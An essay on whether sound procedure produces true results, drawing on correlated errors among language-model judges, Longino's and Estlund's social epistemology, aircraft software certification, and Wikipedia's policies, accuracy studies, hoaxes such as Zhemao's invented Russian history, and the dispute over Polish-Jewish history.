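Statisticians can express partial dependence as a number of effective votes. Let ρ be the average correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together. The average of n equally variable votes has 1 + (n − 1)ρ times the variance that it would have if the votes were uncorrelated. The n votes are therefore only as steady as a smaller number of independent ones:

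effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0, nine votes count as nine, and with ρ at 1 they count as one.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine language models from seven model families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the number of effective votes was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, because at this correlation the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

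The majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine models with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Agreement was still informative. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them, while the majority was right on 63.1% of the rest. Kohli's figures imply that the models were unanimous on about 40% of the pairs that the majority got right and 10% of those it got wrong, so unanimity multiplied the odds that the majority was right by nearly 4. But the 9.1% error rate on unanimous pairs was hundreds of times the roughly 0.02% that independent judges would have had.

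The difficulty of the questions, judged by how much the human annotators disagreed, explains little of the correlation between the models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty, the average correlation was only 0.06. Choosing models from different companies didn't remove the correlation. The three most strongly correlated pairs of models each combined models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.603. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456, which fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes wrong answers more likely to match.

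The study's ground truth is itself a vote, which is a weakness because when people read a sentence in different ways, a model that sides with the minority may not be mistaken. Kohli therefore also gave the models 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test with fixed right answers in which a judge picks the better of two responses. There were even fewer effective votes (1.99), yet the majority was right 92.7% of the time. Effective votes measure how far the voters share their errors, not how accurate they are. For example, nine people who each guess by tossing a coin have nine effective votes, but their majority is right half the time.

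The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may share more or fewer errors. The models studied also voted separately, whereas many systems let agents debate before they answer.

### The case for procedure

Counting votes leaves out what people do when they criticise one another's reasons, and the philosopher Helen Longino builds a much stronger case for procedure on such criticism. She starts from a gap between data and theory. Data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions, and if one keeps asking what justifies those assumptions, one eventually reaches some for which there is no evidence. According to Longino, the only safeguard against arbitrary personal preference at that point is criticism by other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her four norms for a community whose criticism is to be effective:

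- It provides places where members can criticise one another's work.
- Its members' beliefs change over time in response to that criticism.
- It makes public the standards by which members argue.
- It grants "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, so that any point of view can contribute, though people may lose their equal standing if they don't respond to criticism.

Longino's argument also applies to fact checks. The toll ledger settles the bridge's date only if the clerks entered the takings on the right day and the first surviving page is the original first page. Rereading the ledger won't test those assumptions, but a sceptical colleague might. A community without such colleagues would probably misread many of its measurements.

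The norms are still rules of conduct, and the bridge editors could follow all four. Their talk page is open to anyone, their standards are public, and they would change the date if someone gave them a good reason. But nobody who has seen the ledger happens to join the discussion.

Philosophers disagree about what Longino's norms achieve. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that objectivity in Longino's sense amounts to agreement about standards that depend on context. Wray (2022), in *A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology*, defends her view that social processes make the results of inquiry more than subjective opinion. Even if Wray is right, a result can be more than subjective opinion and still be wrong, as the bridge entry is about the year.

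More communication may not always help, either. In a mathematical model by Kevin Zollman, a community where everyone hears from everyone has a real chance of settling permanently on the wrong theory. A community whose members each hear from only two neighbours is slower but more likely to settle on the right one. Zollman suggests that dense communication led doctors to give up too early on the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. But Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner found that the danger almost disappears in larger groups, or when one theory is clearly better than the other, so the model gives little reason to restrict discussion in general.

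Goldman instead tests a practice by whether it leads people to true beliefs. In *Foundations of social epistemics* he rejects consensus as the standard for judging social procedures, and *Veritistic Social Epistemology* (2000) includes the practices of editors, publishers and referees among those that should be assessed this way. By this test, openness is worth having when it makes people more accurate. If a jury reaches better verdicts when forensic laboratories can't see one another's reports, the laboratories should keep their reports from one another.

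This is the right test for an encyclopedia of facts, but it is hard to apply. Koppl and colleagues could count errors in the reports only because the right answers were already known. Testing whether a conduct rule makes an encyclopedia more accurate likewise requires finding out independently whether some of its entries are true. Longino would add that the evidence for the right answers needs criticism too. She complains that theories of knowledge centred on individuals take evidence for granted instead of asking how something comes to count as evidence.

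In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2009) also defends procedure, but because people sometimes ought to accept an outcome even when it is wrong. His subject is democracy, but his model is the jury trial. A jailer who believes that a properly convicted prisoner is innocent should still not release him, partly because trials tend to reach correct verdicts. If courts convicted people at random, it would be hard to see why a jailer should obey them. Fairness alone couldn't give a verdict this authority, because a coin toss is also fair.

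Estlund calls this view epistemic proceduralism. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* he also argues that anyone who values a procedure for responding to good reasons must accept a standard outside the procedure, because calling some reasons better than others already relies on one. *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* does without such a standard for democratic decisions, partly because reasonable people hold different values. That argument has little force for a fact like the year a bridge opened, which doesn't depend on anyone's values.

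Estlund's argument carries over well to a shared knowledge base, but it supports only a modest conclusion. If the woman who crossed the bridge on opening day in 1933 loses the discussion on the talk page, she has a good reason to stop reverting the entry, since an encyclopedia in which nobody accepts defeat would be unusable, but hardly any reason to believe that the bridge opened in 1932. Estlund grants that a democratic decision gives no especially important reason for belief to someone who already knows better. He also thinks that Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply to democracy. He claims that democratic procedures do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that one could justify to all reasonable citizens, but he allows that more accurate procedures may exist.

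### Does a sound process show that software is sound?

Engineers have argued over a very similar question about software that lives depend on. Certifiers of aircraft software rely on a standard called DO-178, now in version C. *A formal experiment to assess the efficacy of certification standards* (2014) explains that certifiers evaluate the software by examining parts of the process that produced it, such as the requirements and the design. Ideally, someone would prove that software is correct whenever its development meets the standard's objectives, but the paper presents this as a goal, not as something already known.

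The National Research Council committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but judged the correlation too weak to count as evidence that a particular program is dependable, since "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software". In a factory, inspectors can test a few bolts and infer the quality of the rest, because the same process makes large numbers of identical bolts. Software engineers rarely make the same thing twice, so they can infer little about one program from evidence about another. The committee therefore wanted developers to state exactly what a program will do and under what conditions, and to back the claim with tests and analysis of the program itself.

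The best evidence that good conduct can be a sign of accuracy comes from aviation. When the committee reported, investigators had linked software to only a handful of civil aircraft incidents, and many people credited the certification process. The committee suspected that much of the benefit came from the safety culture that the standard encourages. If so, good paperwork is a sign of good software where that culture exists, but a company without it could copy the paperwork and gain little.

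Aviation is also an imperfect example of judging by conduct alone, because its certifiers require results as well as procedures. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), DO-178C calls for test and analysis records alongside review and process records. The evidence has to demonstrate the property the developer claims, so having it on file is not enough.

The committee complained of a pervasive lack of evidence about how often software fails and which development methods work, so its verdict is mainly about who bears the burden of proof. The National Research Council report treats software as "guilty until proven innocent". The committee still wanted a rigorous process, but for a different purpose. Without careful records, nobody could show that the program on the aircraft is the one the engineers tested.

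Encyclopedia entries fall somewhere between bolts and programs. No two make quite the same claim, but thousands of opening dates may come from the same kinds of newspaper and be handled under the same rules, so the error rate among some of them is evidence about the others.

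## What do Wikipedia's rules require, and how accurate is the result?

Wikipedia has enough similar entries for an error rate to be meaningful, and researchers have tried to measure that rate in several ways. How much the rules contribute to the results depends on what they require of editors.

English Wikipedia's three core content policies are verifiability, no original research and neutral point of view. Despite the name, they are largely rules about conduct, because editors can enforce them just by comparing an article with its sources.

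Wikipedia's verifiability policy puts the burden of proof on whoever adds a claim. If anyone has challenged the claim or is likely to, that editor must cite a reliable source that directly supports it. Once the editor has cited one in good faith, anyone who wants to remove the claim must name a specific problem with it. Exceptional claims need several high-quality sources. Bayes' rule supports this, since an initially improbable claim needs stronger evidence to become probable.

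The ban on original research bars editors from publishing their own discoveries or combining sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. This makes the bridge's toll ledger awkward to use. The verifiability policy counts documents in a public archive as published, and editors may not reject a source just because it is hard to access. But the ledger shows only that the first takings date from May 1933. An editor would have to infer that the bridge opened that year, and a strict colleague could remove the inference. A plaque on the bridge with the year 1933 would be easier to cite, because the policy also counts inscriptions in plain sight as published.

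Neutrality means representing the significant views found in reliable sources, roughly in proportion to their prominence. If newspapers give 1932 and a later history of the bridge gives 1933, the article can report both years and attribute each. Wikipedia's editors can't agree to set neutrality aside, but they can reinterpret it. *Recent research* (2023), in Wikipedia's community newspaper The Signpost, reviews political scientist Sverrir Steinsson's study of 63 articles on subjects that attract pseudoscience, conspiracy theories and extremism. Steinsson graded the neutrality of their opening sections from 2001 to 2020 and found that a gradual reinterpretation of the rule had changed the content considerably. Articles that had treated fringe claims as one side of a debate came to describe them as false.

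The remaining rules cover how editors treat one another. Editors must be civil and assume good faith, which means presuming that others are trying to help unless there is clear evidence otherwise. They should settle disagreements by consensus, which depends on the quality of the arguments, not a count of votes. Under the three-revert rule, administrators can block an editor who undoes other people's work on a page more than three times in 24 hours, with exceptions for cases such as obvious vandalism. Wikipedia's edit warring policy rejects the defence that the editor's version was right.

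### "Verifiability, not truth"

From about 2005 until 2012, the verifiability policy contained the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth". Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* recounts that early contributors wrote about what they knew and often cited weak sources, including personal blogs. As the site grew, its editors no longer all knew one another. The rule's purpose was practical, since an editor can't easily tell whether a stranger is an expert but can read the source the stranger cites. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said that the related ban on original research began mainly as a way to deal with physics cranks.

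The old policy, quoted in The Wikipedian's *Verifiability and Truth*, explained that the phrase was about whether readers could check that a reliable source had published the material, "not whether editors think unsourced material is true". The phrase therefore contrasted verifiability with editors' opinions about the truth. It did not permit editors to publish falsehoods, and in 2006 Wales was already telling them to remove unsourced speculation "aggressively".

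Many readers nevertheless took the sentence to mean that Wikipedia didn't care about truth, and editors rewrote the passage after a long consultation in 2012. A copy of the policy from April 2024 keeps the old phrase only in a footnote. The new wording is less provocative, but it doesn't help the woman who crossed the bridge on opening day.

Some editors wanted a larger change. Wikipedia's "Verifiability, and truth" essay argues for requiring claims to be both verifiable and true, and advises editors to look up their sources' own sources. Doing so would have shown the bridge editors that all three newspapers depended on one press notice. Wikipedia's "Verifiability but not false" essay adds that five reliable sources repeating an error don't justify printing a known falsehood. Both essays are advice from contributors rather than policy, but the policy does let editors agree to leave out a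 well-sourced claim. If the bridge editors came to believe the ledger, they could delete 1932 without breaking any rule, though they might still have trouble adding 1933.

The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse ran into this difficulty with Wikipedia's article on the Haymarket affair, an 1886 bombing in Chicago that led to the trial of eight anarchists. According to his 2012 account in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, the article said that the prosecution had offered no evidence connecting the defendants to the bombing. Messer-Kruse knew from studying the trial records that it had. Editors reverted his correction because it relied on primary sources. When he later cited his own book, they told him that one historian's view couldn't outweigh the many books that disagreed.

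*The Truth of Wikipedia* (Tkacz, 2012) argues that the site still faces questions of truth, although many people think neutrality replaced them. The Haymarket case supports this, because the editors relied on the majority of books, and that majority was wrong about what happened in court. But it would be unfair to blame the editors for much more than excessive caution. A crank, like a historian, can say that he has read the original documents and that all the other historians are mistaken. Editors who haven't seen the documents will find it hard to tell the two apart, so a rule that keeps out the crank will sometimes keep out the historian.

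### From the talk page to the Arbitration Committee

In an invented dispute, an editor called Dora finds the toll ledger in the county archive and changes the bridge's opening date to 1933. Another editor, Ed, changes it back, because the newspapers give 1932 and the ledger doesn't mention an opening. They argue on the talk page, and if they can't agree, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, take the ledger to a noticeboard where editors assess sources, or open a request for comment. A request for comment invites the wider community into the discussion, often for about a month. An uninvolved editor may then sum up the arguments and declare a consensus.

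Suppose the consensus is 1932 and Dora won't accept it. She restores 1933 four times in an afternoon, and an administrator blocks her for a day. She returns under a second account and starts insulting Ed. If the quarrel gets much worse, it could reach the Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers that is the last resort for serious conduct disputes.

Under Wikipedia's arbitration policy, the committee doesn't rule on content. Editors elect arbitrators for their judgment and their experience of the site, so an arbitrator has no special authority on when a bridge opened. The committee would examine Dora's edits and messages, find that she had broken several rules, and perhaps ban her from the subject. The verdict on her conduct would be fair, but the entry would still give the wrong year.

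The committee took on one new case in June 2026, about the article on Michael Jackson. Czarking0 reports in *Think, and not just about content* that the case involved "meatpuppets", people who edit on someone else's behalf, and ended with indefinite bans for five accounts. Bans like these can make an article more accurate by breaking up a group that has packed the discussion, but the remaining editors still have to work out which claims are true.

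There is a good argument for this restraint. If arbitrators could decide content, about fifteen volunteers would become the final authority on every contested subject, from vaccines to border disputes, and their mistakes would be hard to reverse. Under the current rules, another editor can reopen the question of the bridge next year with a better source.

### How accurate are the articles?

The best-known comparison dates from December 2005, when the journal *Nature* asked experts to review science articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopaedia Britannica* without telling them which was which. In 42 pairs of articles, the reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 per article against 2.9. The comparison became famous for showing that the two were close, although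 Wikipedia had roughly a third more of these problems.

Britannica published a long rebuttal in March 2006. It objected that *Nature* had sent reviewers extracts and rearranged text, some of it from publications other than the main encyclopedia, and had then counted missing material as omissions. It also complained that *Nature* hadn't checked the reviewers' criticisms. *Nature* stood by its results. The second complaint weakens the comparison less than the first, because reviewers who didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading would probably have made mistakes about both. The study covered only a small set of science articles, and volunteers have since largely rewritten Wikipedia.

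Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, instead looked for contradictions within Wikipedia. They took 700 random facts, each a short statement that makes sense on its own, from a copy of the English edition dated 1 November 2024. An AI system called CLAIRE searched the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions and flagged 44 of the facts. People checked those 44 and confirmed that 23 contradicted another statement in Wikipedia.

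From this, Semnani and colleagues estimate that 3.3% of facts in the English Wikipedia contradict another fact there, give or take 1.7 percentage points at 99% confidence. They call this a lower bound because CLAIRE can miss contradictions. The estimate amounts to between 37.6 and 121.9 million facts across the whole encyclopedia.

A contradiction proves there is an error but doesn't show which statement is wrong. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave the age of his colleague Lúcio Costa in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gave his date of birth as February 1902, which would have made him 34 for most of that year. To know which article is wrong, a reader needs a birth record or a source based on one.

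The 3.3% measures contradictions, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. If one page gives the wrong year for the bridge and five others give the right one, all six statements contradict another statement, but only one is false. If every page gives 1932, the search finds no contradiction, even if that year is wrong. In a separate collection of 331 contradictions, mostly from Wikipedia's more important articles, about a tenth came from different definitions or interpretations of a term, so both statements may be correct. Another 23% were numbers that differed by one, often years, like 1932 and 1933.

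The paper also gives rates by subject, including 17.7% for history and 5.6% for mathematics. The appendix describes these as rates of "potentially inconsistent claims". They can't be shares of facts with confirmed contradictions, because all the quoted rates are well above the overall share of 3.3%. They therefore don't show that history articles are three times as unreliable as mathematics articles.

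Semnani and colleagues also asked eight experienced editors to search articles for contradictions. The editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose. The trial was small, but it suggests that many contradictions survive because nobody has compared the right two pages.

Low error figures can mislead too. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) reports that 0.034% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites have been retracted. Few scientific papers are ever retracted, so the share would be small even if editors never removed a citation to one. A better test would be how many citations to retracted papers editors have removed or marked, and how quickly.

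### What happens to planted errors?

A sample of articles shows which errors remain, but not how many errors editors have already removed. To measure that, a researcher can add false claims and see how many editors catch. Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) describes an early attempt by the professor Alexander Halavais, who made false edits such as giving the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under* an Oscar. Volunteers removed all of the errors within three hours, sooner than he expected. This result probably overstates how well Wikipedia catches errors, because the site lists each contributor's edits, so an editor who catches one false claim can quickly find the rest.

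The philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to reduce this problem. Magnus (2008), in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*, reports an experiment in which he planted 36 false claims in articles about philosophers and their work, while making the connection between his edits harder to spot. After 48 hours he removed whatever was left. His published data, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, include every claim and what happened to it:

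| Time after planting | Claims removed |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour | 6 |
| 1 to 8 hours | 8 |
| 8 to 48 hours | 1 |
| Not removed within 48 hours | 21 |

Editors had flagged three of the 21 surviving claims as needing a source, so half of the 36 claims had drawn some response.

Almost all the removals came in the first eight hours, which suggests that people who watch new edits as they arrive made them. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, notes that editors on "vandal patrol" fixed 20 to 25% of the claims. If the patrollers miss an error, it stays until a reader happens to recognize it. 48 hours of data can't show how long that takes, but it would be a mistake to assume that the surviving claims would have kept disappearing at the early rate.

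The corrections weren't independent, either. One editor undid the false claims about George Santayana, Norman Malcolm and Thomas Hill Green within minutes of each other, without giving a reason. Another undid three more together. Editors therefore noticed an error independently fewer than 15 times.

The editors' stated reasons had little to do with whether the claims were true. One of them removed the claim that Michel Foucault had painted pictures of his mother and the Eiffel Tower, and sent a scripted warning about adding content without a reliable source. The editor who removed an invented nickname for Martin Heidegger called it "undue weight to trivial assertion". Both objections would have applied equally if the claims had been true. Editors did not remove an invented Vienna Circle card game called Whistenschaft, or a remark attributed to Karl Popper that nothing prepares the mind for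 philosophy like milking a cow.

Magnus's experiment had no comparison group of true claims, so its results show how fast editors remove false claims but not how well they distinguish them from true ones. Suppose editors also remove 15 out of every 36 true but unsourced additions by unknown users. Surviving for two days would then be no evidence that a claim is true, because true and false claims would survive equally often. If editors remove only 2 in 36 true additions, survival multiplies the odds that a claim is true by about 1.6 (34/21).

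Magnus repeated the experiment and, in *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (2023), calls the results "surprisingly similar". Scientific American reports that editors again removed more than a third of the errors within 48 hours. Magnus acknowledges that the method is crude. Still, Wikipedia's community and practices had changed a great deal since the first experiment, so one might have expected a higher rate. Perhaps the new practices help more with other errors, such as damaging claims about living people, where the rules are much stricter.

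### What does civility contribute?

Civility rules affect whether people stay. For *Toxic comments are associated with reduced activity of volunteer editors on Wikipedia* (2023), Ivan Smirnov, Camelia Oprea and Markus Strohmaier analysed 57 million comments on the personal talk pages of 8.5 million editors, across the six most active language editions. After receiving a toxic comment, editors were active for half a day to two days less in the short term, and were more likely to leave altogether. The data are observational, so some of these editors may have been losing interest already, but the pattern held in all six editions.

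Polite enforcement can drive people away too. The Signpost (2012) summarises a study that links the English edition's declining editor retention to changes the community made to manage quality as it grew rapidly. A newcomer who adds a true fact without a source may well get the same scripted warning that Magnus got for a false one. The warning doesn't break any civility rule, but the newcomer may never come back.

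It is harder to show that keeping more editors makes the articles more accurate. More editors should notice more errors, and Stanford FSI's *Inauthentic Editing* describes good-faith editors as already "spread thin" across six million English pages. But it also matters which editors stay. Steinsson attributes much of the improvement in Wikipedia's treatment of fringe subjects to early disputes in which defenders of fringe claims lost and then left, though their departure would have lowered the count of active editors.

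*The wisdom of polarized crowds*, a 2019 study by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues, comes closer to measuring the articles themselves. It estimates editors' political leanings from whether they contributed more to liberal or conservative articles, then compares the groups who wrote articles on politics, social issues and science. Groups with a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives produced better articles than groups of like-minded editors, and the effect was clearest in politics. The balanced groups also had longer debates on talk pages, kept closer to the substance and appealed to Wikipedia's policies more often.

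This is good evidence that disagreement can be productive under Wikipedia's rules, and it fits Longino's view that criticism from people with different assumptions improves the result. But the study graded articles on Wikipedia's own quality scale, which rewards features such as broad coverage and good sourcing. The bridge entry, with its three newspapers, could score well on it. The study also compared groups of editors who all worked under the same civility rules, so it can't show how much those rules contributed. Most plausibly, civility helps indirectly, by keeping opponents talking long enough to find each other's mistakes.

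### The defenders' case

Wikipedia's defenders argue that open editing, public histories and enforceable policies together correct errors better than critics expected, and have done so for 25 years. Their argument doesn't depend on any single rule producing true entries. The ecologist Ian Ramjohn told Scientific American that in 2004 he found the article on the government of Trinidad and Tobago ten years out of date and fixed it in minutes. A reader of a printed encyclopedia would have had to write to the publisher and wait for the next edition.

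Avieson makes a similar case from the COVID-19 pandemic in *Editors, sources and the go back button*. While Facebook, YouTube and Twitter struggled to contain misinformation, Wikipedia's volunteers blocked false material and provided health information with credible references. The rules probably work best on a subject like this. Many editors were watching, and the most reliable sources were medical ones whose authors had done the testing. The verifiability policy let Wikipedia benefit from that testing without repeating it.

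The available measurements are consistent with Wikipedia being largely reliable. CLAIRE and its human checkers found no contradiction for about 97% of the sampled facts, and researchers have often judged Wikipedia comparable to traditional encyclopedias. Magnus, who has spent years testing it, calls it "a perfectly good source" when not much depends on being right, but not one to use "if your life were on the line". These findings don't show how much the rules contribute, because there is no second Wikipedia with the same volunteers and different rules to compare it with. Some of the success must come from the volunteers' knowledge, the quality of published sources and the number of readers.

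The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that human page views in some months of 2025 were about 8% lower than a year earlier. It partly blames AI search tools that answer questions without sending people to the source. Ramjohn and others worry that fewer visitors will mean fewer new editors and slower corrections. If they are right, Wikipedia could become less accurate even while everyone who still edits it follows the rules.

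## How do false entries survive among well-behaved editors?

Researchers and journalists have traced several false entries from the first edit to their discovery. These histories help explain how such entries get past editors who are trying to keep them out, which an error rate doesn't. In most of these cases somebody broke a rule, but other editors couldn't easily see the breach, and what they could see looked like good work.

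### The silver mine at Kashin

Chinese Wikipedia once had a detailed article on a silver mine that never existed, the great mine of Kashin in the medieval Russian principality of Tver. It covered the soil, the refining process and a workforce that included 30,000 slaves, and related articles described wars in which the dukes of Moscow tried to seize the mine. Kashin is a real town, though, and Tver and Moscow were real rivals. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* reports that one contributor, known as Zhemao, had created 206 articles and contributed to hundreds more.

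Zhemao followed the rules that other editors could easily check. She wrote in the flat tone of an encyclopedia, cited sources and fitted her inventions around real events. Her profile also made her seem like an expert by claiming a degree in Russian history, a diplomat parent and a Russian husband. In early 2022 John Yip, a veteran editor, gave her an award for her work.

Meanwhile she was breaking rules that were harder to police. Some of her citations were false, and she ran at least four accounts that made one another look credible, so an editor counting her supporters would count her several times. To expose the false citations, someone had to look them up, and probably few of her colleagues could have read an obscure book on medieval Russia. They assumed good faith, as the rules asked them to. Comparing her articles wouldn't have helped, since she had written many of them to fill gaps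 in earlier ones.

The novelist Yifan exposed her in June 2022, after he came across the mine while looking for ideas. He noticed that Russian Wikipedia's articles on the period were shorter than the Chinese ones, or missing. A footnote about medieval mining cited a paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century. Slashdot's *A Bored Chinese Housewife Spent Years Falsifying Russian History On Wikipedia*, which reproduces long extracts from a report by Vice, adds that other citations gave pages or editions that did not exist. The people Yifan consulted also pointed out that Russian historical records did not mention the wars she described.

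The false footnotes showed only that the articles lacked support. The absence of the wars from historical records was better evidence that the articles were false, because fighting that supposedly went on from 1305 to 1485 would have left traces there.

Zhemao apologised and admitted that she had only a high-school education. She could not read scholarly articles in their original language, so she had put them through a translation tool and filled the gaps from her imagination. Yip, who helped to review nearly 300 articles she had worked on, told Vice that Zhemao had "single-handedly invented a new way to undermine Wikipedia".

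### Which hoaxes last?

Few hoaxes survive as long as Zhemao's. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) analyzes 21,218 articles that English Wikipedia editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. Volunteers called patrollers check each new article, usually within an hour of its creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the patrol and 92% within a day. Detection slowed sharply after that, and about 4% of the hoaxes lasted more than a month and 1% more than a year.

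Surviving the first day is therefore good evidence that an article is genuine, but further survival adds much less. If editors never flagged genuine articles, surviving a day would multiply the odds that an article is genuine by about 12, because only 8% of the hoaxes lasted that long. Half of those lasted at least another month, so surviving that extra month would only double the odds. Even these figures overstate the evidence, because Kumar and colleagues could count only the hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

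Some false entries gained credibility while they went undetected. An article about an invented war, the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years. Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal god, appeared in at least one nonfiction book, which an editor could then have cited as a published source. Anyone who traced the claim back through the book's sources would probably have ended up at Wikipedia.

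To find out what surviving hoaxes had in common, Kumar and colleagues took 301 that had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day. They compared these with equal numbers of failed hoaxes, genuine articles and genuine articles that editors had wrongly flagged. Plain text here means words, not links, references, information boxes or other formatting.

| | Length in words (median) | Share of plain text (mean) | Links to other articles (median) |
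|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, never flagged | 71 | 58% | 12 |
| Hoax that survived | 134 | 71% | 11 |
| Genuine, wrongly flagged | 81 | 81% | 3 |
| Hoax caught on patrol | 105 | 92% | 0 |

The surviving hoaxes looked more like normal Wikipedia articles than genuine articles wrongly flagged as hoaxes did. Kumar and colleagues infer that reviewers of new articles give a lot of weight to formatting. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) also found that hoaxes differ from genuine articles in appearance, though not much in how many links they contain. Good formatting suggests experience with Wikipedia, and experienced editors may well write fewer hoaxes, but anyone can learn the formatting.

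Kumar and colleagues then tested casual readers. They paired 64 surviving hoaxes with genuine articles of similar appearance and asked people to pick the hoax without searching the web. The readers were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article with fewer links, although the hoaxes were usually longer.

A program trained on the same problem picked the hoax 86% of the time, also without checking any facts. It did better because it also used the author's history and how the article fit into the rest of the site. About a quarter of surviving hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 3% of genuine articles. Hoaxers also seem to have planted references to their subjects. Among subjects that another page had mentioned before their article was created, the first mention was less than an hour old at that point for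 24% of surviving hoaxes, compared with under 5% of genuine articles.

This supports judging by conduct, because the record held far more information than readers were using. The program even found a hoax that had lasted nearly seven years, about a supposed popcorn entrepreneur called Steve Moertel. But a patient hoaxer can build a good history. Zhemao had been editing for a decade, so a program that trusted long-standing accounts would have trusted hers.

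### The dispute over Polish-Jewish history

Unlike a hoaxer, who knows the entry is false, editors on both sides of a dispute over history may believe what they write. Much of their argument is about which sources count as reliable.

The historians Grabowski and Klein examined 25 articles and nearly 300 discussion and administrative pages on English Wikipedia for *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023). They argue that a small group of editors gave the site's coverage of Jews and Poles in the Second World War a Polish nationalist slant by playing down Polish antisemitism and exaggerating how much Poles had helped Jews. Grabowski had already criticised the coverage in a Polish newspaper in 2020. The two were looking for distortions and the reasons they lasted, so their study doesn't estimate what share of the coverage is wrong.

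In one of their cases, reading a single source was enough to show that a claim was unsupported. In 2011 an editor added to the article on the town of Stawiski that a Jewish militia had deported Poles, and cited an essay that contained no such claim. The same editor reverted attempts to change the text in 2013 and 2015. When another editor corrected it in 2018, a colleague restored the old version, which had a citation and had been there for years, as the more "sourced and stable" one. Administrators finally compared the essay with the claim and, without needing to know what had happened in Stawiski, found no support for it and banned the colleague from the topic.

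Other disputes required more knowledge to judge. The Wikipedia biography of Richard Lukas described the reception of his 1986 book *The Forgotten Holocaust* as "a number of positive reviews, and a single dissenting critical review". Grabowski and Klein object to the impression this gives, because the dissenter was David Engel, an eminent historian of the Holocaust, who had written thirteen pages accusing the book of distortion. Most of the favourable reviews were a page or two long, and several of their authors weren't historians. An administrator can count reviews without training, but has to know the field to decide how much weight each one deserves.

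In the disputes the article describes, the editors whom Grabowski and Klein criticise argued that a writer others called unreliable was an academic, and that their opponents had cherry-picked facts or presented only one side's grievances. They also suspected opponents of acting for Icewhiz, an editor banned from the site. Grabowski and Klein accept that Icewhiz apparently returned under many false accounts, but they think this gave the editors an excuse to dismiss honest critics. prchiz.pl's *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) lists published replies by Piotr Konieczny, who edits as Piotrus, an editor called Volunteer Marek, and Richard Tylman.

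Wikipedia advises its administrators to judge conduct and avoid giving opinions on content. When Icewhiz reported Volunteer Marek in 2018, an administrator doubted that any uninvolved colleague knew enough to tell which of them was right. Both received three-month bans from the topic, though one of them may have been defending a true claim against a false one. In 2019 three administrators dismissed a complaint about unreliable sources and plagiarism as a content dispute. Another administrator, on a different topic, wrote that he "can not, and will not, read each and every source to verify".

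They were volunteers without historical training, and one described the disputes as "a sack of ferrets fighting tooth and claw", so it is easy to sympathise with them. But checking whether a source supports a claim is different from deciding what happened in Poland in 1941. If they refuse to do either, an editor can misquote sources as long as the misquotation takes some effort to detect.

The Arbitration Committee took up the dispute in the summer of 2019. Icewhiz submitted evidence of false claims in several articles, but a strict word limit reduced it to notes that were hard to follow. The arbitrators had no expertise in Polish history and were giving most of their attention to another case. They banned both Icewhiz and Volunteer Marek from the topic. Volunteer Marek was banned for hounding, name-calling and treating the site as a battleground, not for any change to an article, and later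 remarked that the committee "did not find anything wrong with my edits". The committee doesn't rule on content, so this was not evidence that the edits were accurate. Joe Roe, one of the arbitrators, called the case "not our finest hour" in comments to Grabowski and Klein in 2022.

The committee made one ruling that could improve the articles. It required editors working on antisemitism in Poland to use peer-reviewed journals and academic books from reputable publishers. This is still a conduct rule, but it directs editors to work by people who have done research in the archives. SlimVirgin, an experienced editor, called it "the one good thing" to come out of the case.

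In January 2021 an editor called Buidhe tried to get the new rule enforced by reporting that Volunteer Marek had restored sources that weren't scholarly. Administrators voted five to one against punishing Marek, because they thought Buidhe should have discussed the matter further on the talk page before complaining. They also warned Buidhe. One observer, Levivich, objected that a source violation harms the encyclopedia no matter how it is reported.

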